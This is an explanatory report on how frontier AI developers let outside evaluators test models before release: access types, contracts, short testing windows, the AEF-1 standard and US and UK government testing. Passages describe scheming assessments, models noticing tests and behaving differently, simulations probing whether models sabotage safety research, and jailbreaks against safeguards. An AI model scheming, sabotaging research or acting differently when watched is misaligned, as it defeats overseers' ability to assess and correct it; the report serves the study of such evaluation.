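# Incentives for AI developers to let outside evaluators test models before release

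## What pre-deployment access is and who the outside evaluators are

Pre-deployment access is access to an AI model, and to information about it, that the developer gives third-party evaluators before release. These evaluators are organisations separate from the developer that test its models or check its claims about their safety. Some are nonprofits, companies or academic groups, and two of the most important are government bodies. The practice mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model no more than a year behind the state of the art, and a frontier developer as a company that trains such models from scratch or significantly extends what they can do.

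Pre-deployment access takes several forms. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model inputs and reads the outputs, much as a customer would. With white-box access, it can also examine the model's internal workings. The evaluator may test a checkpoint, a version saved during training, that differs from the version later released to the public. The developer may also supply a reduced-safeguard model, with its refusals and filters weakened or removed, because a tester learns little about what a model can do when it refuses. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the public access that any user has, while a select few had earlier or greater access.

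Developers test their own models before release and hire contractors to run other tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls these first-party and second-party evaluations. It identifies three advantages of third-party evaluation, which is done by independent outsiders: thousands of people are willing to do the work, they bring backgrounds and disciplines that developers' staff lack, and they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. The advantage of numbers mostly disappears before release, when the developer gives access to only a handful of organisations. An evaluator that takes the developer's money, or needs its goodwill to see the next model, is only partly independent, somewhere between a contractor and a true third party.

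### What evaluators test, and what a result can change

Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities try to find out whether a model could help someone do things like break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. In April 2026, the nonprofit SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days, with the filter that normally blocks biological content turned off. The model beat every human expert's score on expert-level biology questions. It also did well on longer, multi-step tasks, though SecureBio considered those results less conclusive.

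In tests of safeguards, the protections stay on and the evaluator tries to get past them, usually with a jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks the model into giving an answer its developer meant to block.

Evaluators also test for unwanted behaviour, such as lying to the user or taking actions that nobody asked for. One of them, Apollo Research, focuses on "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a December 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, among others. Apollo judged that model to be about as capable of scheming and as prone to it as other recent models, and unlikely to be able to cause catastrophic harm by scheming.

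An evaluator can also examine the company itself, such as how it monitors the AI agents its staff use or whether its written risk assessment is sound. The nonprofit METR did the latter when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues found work on companies' practices comparatively rare. That is a gap if Charnock and colleagues are right, in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), that a model's risks depend on how its developer uses and governs it internally. An evaluator who can only prompt the model from outside sees little of that internal use and governance.

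A developer that gets a bad result can fix the problem and test again, a cycle that Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). It can also add a safeguard, such as making the model decline certain requests from the general public, or postpone the release. Or it can release the model anyway and disclose the behaviour in the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

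Brundage and colleagues cite safety issues that American and British government testers found and developers addressed before release, but it is hard to say how common this is. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 179 of these findings as significant risks. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate change and attributing it to the finding. The 86% would include any fault that a developer fixed without mentioning the evaluator, so the figure is weak evidence that developers ignore evaluators and better evidence that outsiders can seldom find out whether they do.

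### The main evaluators

Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in comments to NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Two of them are government bodies. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work and lists "priority access to top models" among its resources.

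METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to learn whether developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and refuses money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their products. Apollo Research tests for scheming, deception and sabotage. SecureBio assesses what models can do in biology and how well their safeguards hold. It builds on AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions and disclosures that several evaluation organisations have adopted. Palisade Research studies the capabilities of AI systems. Transluce, a research nonprofit, agreed in November 2026 to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* outlines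 the deal.

Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is new to this role. Anthropic chose it in September 2026 as an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Such an evaluator can observe a model during training and question the staff who build it. Anthropic expects that it and Accenture will each invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, so Faculty looks closer to a second party than a third party in Bommasani and colleagues' terms.

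### Why outsiders, and how far to trust their results

Developers know their own models better than outside evaluators do, but they also have a conflict of interest, and Brundage and colleagues base much of their case for outside testing on it. The company that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also competing on capability, speed and market position, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Even without such pressure, members of a close-knit team may keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away, which outsiders have less reason to do.

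Outside evaluators also bring knowledge that a developer lacks. In a 2024 interview cited in FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, made this point about government testers, saying that much of the expertise on what could harm national security is in government. An evaluator that works with several developers can also compare them and share one developer's good safeguards with the others.

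None of this makes the tests accurate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to be sure a result holds outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, sees the problem growing because each step from a bare model to a working system, and then to several interacting systems, adds sources of variation to the result.

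Models increasingly notice signs that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that the field is losing the ability to evaluate models when they believe nobody is watching. The signs are hard to hide. In April 2026 AISI described placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software safely. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, testified to the US Senate in September that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading. Evaluators sometimes reach no verdict, as when Apollo declined in February 2026 to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

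These doubts weaken reassuring results more than worrying ones. If a model completes a hacking task, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the test. But a model that failed the task might have succeeded with better prompting or a few more days of work, and a model that behaved well may have known it was being tested. Outside testing before release is therefore better at finding problems than at ruling them out, and a developer that advertises a clean result is relying on the weaker kind of evidence. Mallen would probably not go that far. He thinks there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of some long-term goal, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce ranks evaluation results among the best safety evidence the industry has.

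### From GPT-4 to the first government agreements

The practice took shape with GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to test it for weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges that the group skewed towards academics and industry people with ties to English-speaking Western countries. One participant was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. In *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations*, Beth Barnes described ARC as a third-party evaluator for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and said it was testing whether a model could gain resources and evade humans on its own. ARC concluded that GPT-4 probably could not yet do this.

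In that test, ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further to draw out abilities that ordinary prompting misses), and it never had access to the version that OpenAI later released. ARC also tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. Many people mistook these tests for audits, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* later explained that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

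The practice then nearly lapsed. Well into 2024, there was no public sign that METR had received special access to any model after Claude 2, even though developers had spoken in favour of external testing. Google DeepMind was the clearest exception. It gave UK AISI minimal access to a model, and gave a small set of outside groups several weeks of black-box access to a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the option to turn the safety filters down or off.

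Governments revived pre-deployment access. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. That November it published its first evaluation, for which it and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop reported that the model completed 90% of the non-expert-level cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level tasks. The testers also used jailbreaks to get answers that the safeguards should have blocked.

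Both companies had signed voluntarily, and two years later the decision still rests largely with the developer. It picks the evaluators and decides how much they see and how long they have, often only days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". They also bear much of the burden of outside testing. A developer spends staff time on the evaluators, may have to delay a release, and risks an embarrassing finding that a less open rival will never face. The developer benefits too, because a fault caught early does it less harm than an incident. But much of the benefit goes to users, businesses that build on the model, governments, competitors who learn from the findings, and anyone a dangerous model might have harmed, none of whom share the burden. A developer that considers only its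 own gains and losses will tend to allow less outside testing than these groups would want.

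## How private evaluators are brought in before a release

Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with developers or what goes into the resulting reports. Engagements usually follow a similar course, though. The developer picks an evaluator, and the two sign a confidentiality contract and agree on what the evaluator will test. The developer then gives notice of the release and delivers a checkpoint. The evaluator tests it and shows the developer the results. The public sees results only after that, either in the developer's system card or on the evaluator's own site. SecureBio went through this process with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in the second half of 2026. Astra is a useful example because SecureBio published some of the terms.

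### Choosing an evaluator

The developer decides whether to bring in outside evaluators. The main source for the industry's own account of that decision is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers. According to the report, developers engage outsiders at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which is vague. The forum is more specific about where outside work is most valuable, such as for models near or past a capability threshold (a level of ability at which the developer's own safety policy calls for stronger protections) and for new kinds of safeguards. For a model far from any threshold, the forum thinks a narrow check of the developer's own tests may be enough.

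The forum describes several jobs that outsiders can do. They can check the developer's work by rerunning its tests, asking whether those tests measure the right thing, or reviewing the argument that leads from the results to a release decision. For example, a developer that finds its model just below the threshold for doing AI research by itself might want someone to rerun those tests. Outsiders can also use their own methods instead of the developer's, including attacks on the safeguards. And they can design tests that the developer lacks the knowledge to design, such as in biology or classified fields. SecureBio, which runs its own biology tests, provides both independent methods and missing expertise.

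Under this arrangement, the developer's own results largely determine when outside testing looks worthwhile. If those results underrate a model, the developer may give outsiders too small a job, or none. Internal tests of Astra did point to a possible danger. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August while the model was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, citing expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. At launch it confirmed that Astra had reached that threshold. This is a good sign for OpenAI's internal cyber tests, but an outside check matters most when internal tests miss something, and we can't learn about those cases from Astra.

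The developer also has few evaluators to choose from. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and they should show that they can protect confidential information before they receive any. This requirement is reasonable, but it favours evaluators the developer has worked with before, and a newcomer with a better test may find it hard to be chosen.

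### The contract and the scope

The developer and evaluator then sign a confidentiality contract, and outsiders rarely learn its terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) compares twelve evaluation projects, but it judges access and independence from outward signs because the contract terms were secret.

GovAI recommends that such an agreement specify what the evaluator may access, how it must handle information, how the parties will protect its independence, and what legal protection it has. This advice concerns embedded assessments, but most of it also applies to an ordinary test before release. The access clause matters most once testing has begun, because without it a developer can narrow access just when the evaluator wants to follow up on a worrying result. GovAI concedes that nobody can foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need, so even with a careful contract, some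 access will depend on the developer's goodwill.

Security terms can also be too restrictive. A developer may reasonably vet the evaluator's staff, require them to use company-managed devices and log what they do. But GovAI warns that if the developer also controls their notes and records, the assessment may lose its independence, or appear to.

The two sides negotiate the scope, but the developer controls the most important input, the model. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one the public will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version with reduced safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says a version with limited safety training may help, but advises developers to provide only the minimum information an assessment needs. Developers can therefore treat the reduced-safeguard version as optional, even though evaluators request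 it as standard. If a developer refuses to provide it, the evaluator can still measure how well the safeguards work, but has to guess what the model could do without them.

### Notice

Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. Kasten thinks this is too little and expects it to get worse. Only part of that time is available for testing, because the evaluator also has to free up staff, agree on the scope, get the model running with its own software and write up the results. To influence the release, it has to finish early enough for the developer to act.

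For Astra, OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately received four business days, or six calendar days. In its disclosure, SecureBio compared these figures with the 20 business days or more that an independent evaluation often needs according to AEF-1, the voluntary standard it follows.

It is hard to judge how much this harmed the assessment. The 20 days apply to "substantially novel systems", and OpenAI could hardly have called Astra a minor update, since it had announced a large jump in hacking ability. But SecureBio had already tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it did not have to build its tests from nothing. Multiple-choice questions about biology take little time to run on a new model. Longer tasks take more, because the evaluator has to watch where the model gets stuck and work out whether a better prompt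 or tool would get it further. Even with eight days to test GPT-5.5, SecureBio found the longer tasks less conclusive than the rest of the assessment, and a shorter test probably harms them most.

### Why the checkpoint matters

Developers keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release. Giving evaluators an earlier checkpoint allows more time for testing, but that checkpoint may differ more from the final model. The developer decides when to provide the checkpoint, usually by working backwards from a launch date.

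Changing a checkpoint after testing most weakens findings that the model lacks a harmful ability, as does the possibility that the model recognised the test. The Frontier Model Forum itself reports that safety training often makes only shallow changes and leaves harmful abilities within reach, so an ability found in an early checkpoint probably survives in the released model, at least for someone who gets past its safeguards. But an ability that the early checkpoint lacked may still appear in the last weeks of training.

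Results about safeguards and behaviour carry over less well in either direction. A jailbreak that worked during testing may fail against a filter the developer adds later, and the new filter may have weaknesses of its own. If the evaluator reports that a model lies to users, the developer will try to train that out. Someone then has to test the released model again to find out whether it lies less or lies in ways the original test does not detect.

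For these reasons, the forum wants outsiders to have a near-identical version of the model when they rerun the developer's tests and a representative version when they run their own, so that the findings do not reflect temporary features of an unfinished model. A developer could largely avoid this problem by providing an early checkpoint for the slow work and a near-final one for a quick repeat of the most important tests. SecureBio's testing of two GPT-5.5 checkpoints partly followed this approach, though it had only eight days for both.

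A late checkpoint also leaves the developer less time to respond. If evaluators report a serious fault the day before launch, the developer can postpone the launch or release the model with the fault, but it can't fix the fault and test again in time.

### Testing and reporting

The evaluator has the most control during the tests. SecureBio chooses its own methods and takes precautions to keep the developer from learning the answers. If a developer trained a model on the test questions, even by accident, the next result would be meaningless. SecureBio therefore keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on those than on tasks that others have seen. It gives developers overall scores without the solutions, so they cannot tune a model to particular questions. It also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests so it can later search for leaked copies.

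The most common problem at this stage is a lack of time. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken a significant amount of time to develop. Apollo had received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

The evaluator then reports to the developer. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but it does not let them remove poor results. If it withholds something, it tells readers whether the omission affects its conclusions. Other evaluators may have weaker terms.

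The public usually first learns the results from the system card, which the developer writes, so the developer decides how much space the outside evaluator gets. NPR found that system cards can give few details of how testers reached their results. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now". Some evaluators also publish on their own sites. SecureBio does so where it considers disclosure appropriate, to keep anyone from taking its findings out of context.

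The security company Irregular did the same for Astra. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on average in 59% of attempts at a set of long hacking scenarios, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. On a separate set of shorter challenges, it scored 52% for evading detection, barely above Sol's 51%. Irregular concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, which agrees with OpenAI's own rating. A separate report is most valuable when it disagrees with the developer's, but this one still gives readers figures to compare with OpenAI's.

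### How long evaluators get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, is a public list of testing periods. Miclchen compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6, corrected it after spot checks, and refers readers who need verified figures to the original system cards and evaluators' reports. The table gives miclchen's figures for 2025 and 2026 and includes government testers for comparison. The Astra figure comes from NPR.

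| Model | Developer | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 2025 | Apollo, UK AISI | Less than 1 week each |
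| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| | | | CAISI | 1-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| | | | CAISI | 1-week window |
| | | | Apollo | Undisclosed, under 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |

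Some of these figures count the days the evaluator had access, and others count the days it worked. The two entries for o3 may agree if the system card's figure is in working days. miclchen also left out every test whose length nobody had disclosed, so typical tests could be longer or shorter than the table suggests.

Even so, almost nothing in it comes near 20 business days. The exception is GPT-5. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, exactly 20 weekdays later. METR spent about three weeks of that time on the evaluation and shared preliminary results on 1 August, so OpenAI had six days to consider them before the release.

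The OpenAI rows show that METR had three weeks with GPT-5 and SecureBio had four business days with Astra. These windows are hard to compare because METR's open-ended tests of AI agents may need longer than SecureBio's biology tests. Short windows are also not new. In September 2024, METR had OpenAI's o1-preview for only six days before its evaluation ended. Comparing SecureBio's two engagements is fairer. Its time fell from six weekdays with GPT-5.5, within an eight-day window, to four with Astra a few months later, though two engagements are too few to establish a trend.

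### Differences between developers

OpenAI has the fullest public record of external testing among the five companies that outsiders most often compare. METR, SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo have all tested its models before or around release, and in 2025 it gave METR the longest testing periods in the table. More than 70 testers from Microsoft's AI Red Team also spent several weeks on GPT-5, though Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so hardly independent.

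Where the testing period has been disclosed, Anthropic has given private evaluators about a week at most. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged that outside testers had worked at "fairly short notice" and with "very rapid turnaround". In February 2025 METR had about a week with a new model from Anthropic and about a week with one from OpenAI, which later gave it more time. Anthropic has been more open in another respect, letting METR examine its written assessment of sabotage risk and, in November 2026, how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Evaluators can do that work without a launch deadline, but it does not replace tests of the next model.

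miclchen found only one disclosure of how long Google DeepMind gave outside testers, a "number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. That was long by later standards. Without newer figures, outsiders can't tell whether the company still gives testers that much time.

Meta and xAI are not on the list, so the public cannot compare them with the others. They may still let outsiders test their models, since miclchen included only tests of known length. Executives of Meta and of SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, have since signed a joint document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA. According to NPR, the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could keep that promise by having an auditor review its procedures once a year, without showing anyone an unreleased model.

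The differences therefore partly reflect how much was disclosed. OpenAI's four days for Astra look bad because SecureBio published the number. A developer that gave its evaluators two days, and chose evaluators who did not disclose this, would not appear in the table.

### AEF-1 and the limits of disclosure

AEF-1 is meant to make such numbers routinely public. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations, and dates it 4 December 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published it under the title *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*.

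Its conditions fall under five headings, which SecureBio lists along with its own way of meeting them:

- The evaluator should obtain enough access and resources for the job. SecureBio discloses which versions of the model it had and states publicly if they were insufficient.
- It should keep conflicts of interest to a minimum. The developer may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and SecureBio accepts no funding that depends on its results.
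- It should keep its autonomy in analysis, including the choice of methods and the wording of its public report.
- It should describe its methods and results in enough detail for readers to interpret them.
- It should protect sensitive information, such as trade secrets or details that would help someone build a weapon.

SecureBio helped write the standard and has adopted it, and METR fills in the checklist in its reports. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, which announces the group's launch, also lists speakers from the research organisation RAND and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, but speaking at the launch does not mean that their organisations adopted the standard. In September 2026 the forum published a separate open letter on embedded evaluators.

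Evaluators adopt AEF-1, but they do not decide how long a test lasts. The standard advises that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" but does not require a minimum. SecureBio follows AEF-1 in every assessment, and a four-day test was evidently compatible with the standard as long as SecureBio disclosed the test's length.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that even the disclosures have large gaps. The checklist covers people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not people who left the developer a month ago or are waiting for a job offer from it. Scientific journals commonly count older interests. PNAS, for instance, includes those from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered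 OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention his earlier job.

AEF-1 forbids the company whose model is under test from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman also finds no express ban on control by that company's rival, only a duty to disclose the rival's stake. Anthropic invested in the AI company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The case shows only that such ties form easily in a small field.

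Some of this criticism is a little hard on the evaluators. Bak-Coleman cites a METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it, even though the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". But METR reported the job talks in its own list of disclosures, which was more than the checklist required. The forum could close most of these gaps with a few extra questions.

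Better questions would not give anyone more time, however. Disclosure helps readers, who can give less weight to a clean result from a four-day test. It may also embarrass a developer, and NPR could report the Astra figures only because SecureBio had published them. It is unclear whether embarrassment changes what developers do. Every 2026 test in the table took place after AEF-1 came out and lasted well under 20 business days. The tests might have been even shorter without the standard, but nothing in the table suggests that it has made them longer.

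An evaluator could go further and refuse to test on such terms. It would then lose its only look at the model, and perhaps its invitation to test the next one. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address this pressure. The developer would lose a paragraph in its system card, unless another evaluator accepted the same terms. Apollo came closest to refusing when it withheld a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic noted this in the system card and released the model.

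## How the US and British governments test models before release

The American and British government bodies that test unreleased models do so under voluntary agreements, much as private evaluators do. But developers have more reasons to stay on good terms with governments, which buy AI systems, control exports and may write stricter rules. A private evaluator such as SecureBio can offer a developer little beyond expertise and some credibility.

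### What CAISI's agreements provide

CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had renegotiated the first two to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports.

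Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release and do research with the developers. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. The Frontier Model Forum treats giving private evaluators such models as optional. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where testers can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons or hacking. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

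By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced, unreleased models. That total does not show how many tests came early enough to affect a release, or whether any developer changed a model as a result. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

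CAISI's position is weak. It has no permanent legal standing, and *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that one director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials reportedly worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, a former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months. According to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, the centre still had no permanent head, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

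Meta was the main American developer missing from the May announcement. In June the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for federal review, and *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) called it the lone holdout among major US developers. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reported that Meta hoped to sign soon. In August Meta was invited to a White House briefing on government testing, but neither Meta nor CAISI appears to have announced a signed agreement since.

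### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

CAISI's agreements cover several kinds of risk. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a separate procedure for one of them, hacking. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies 60 days to design it: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, has only an advisory role.

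Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its model's score.

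Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts. First, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered. Second, it can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". Third, the developer and the government can choose those partners together. These organisations get the model early, partly to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

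The 30-day period ends when the first trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before public release. The government could therefore see a model earlier than many news reports suggest, since they describe the 30 days as a period before public release. However, 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that offers three days has still taken part. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so only the full period would be in line with AEF-1's advice.

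The same clause makes access subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use of the model and nondisclosure. These rules address some of a developer's obvious fears, such as a leak of the model or an official passing its secrets to a rival. But under section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer seeking a remedy for a leak would have to rely on a contract or another law.

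Clause (c) bars any reading of section 3 that would authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Congress could still create one, and the government keeps its other powers. The administration used one of those powers that same month to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns, forcing the company to suspend access. It had lifted the controls by 30 June, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic could then offer Fable 5 widely, but it restored access to Mythos 5 only for a limited group of approved American organisations.

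### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft of the order would have let the government have a covered model for up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes in the signed order, which cut the limit to 30 days and added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

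The cut from 90 days matters because that is a long time to hold back a finished model while competitors release theirs. But Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the change only a "minor win" for the industry. The government still sets the standard for covered models, and companies still fear that the voluntary system will become compulsory. Developers don't have to offer any days, so the higher limit would have hurt them mainly if the government had come to expect the full 90.

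The White House completed the framework by its 1 August deadline but has published very little about what it added to the order. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes voluntary tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If they were right, the framework mainly gave the largest developers a formal procedure rather than a new kind of test.

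OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the White House framework for overseeing the most advanced AI, according to an Axios report relayed in tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. They had still not seen the details of the final version on 4 August, the day of the White House briefing. The administration planned to share the criteria for which models are covered, and the methods for assessing those models, only with developers and researchers who need this information. Smaller companies are worse off because, as Semafor pointed out, a company outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

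According to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026), OpenAI said it had asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's AI safety specialists at the centre of any cybersecurity testing. OpenAI already worked with those specialists, and having a single point of contact would presumably take less staff time than dealing separately with Commerce and the NSA.

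CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review under the new process, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the experience "productive". The framework was still confidential at the time. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. There is no public figure for how long the US government had Astra, although there is one for SecureBio.

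### UK AISI and the dispute over first access

UK AISI has more money than CAISI and publishes more of its work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one of UK AISI's methods. The researchers make a model a research assistant in a simulated AI company and watch whether it sabotages safety research. They also test whether the model can tell such a simulation from real use. They applied the method to Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

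Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, but not that of GPT-5. This reasoning can help testers tell whether poor work is deliberate sabotage or a mistake. Results for two companies' models may therefore rest on different evidence.

AISI later ran an expanded version of these tests on pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, as part of a continuing collaboration with Anthropic. Microsoft also signed an agreement with AISI, around the time it signed with CAISI.

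UK AISI's access depended partly on the US government. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, a first for the company. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them, which likely explains Anthropic's decision. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

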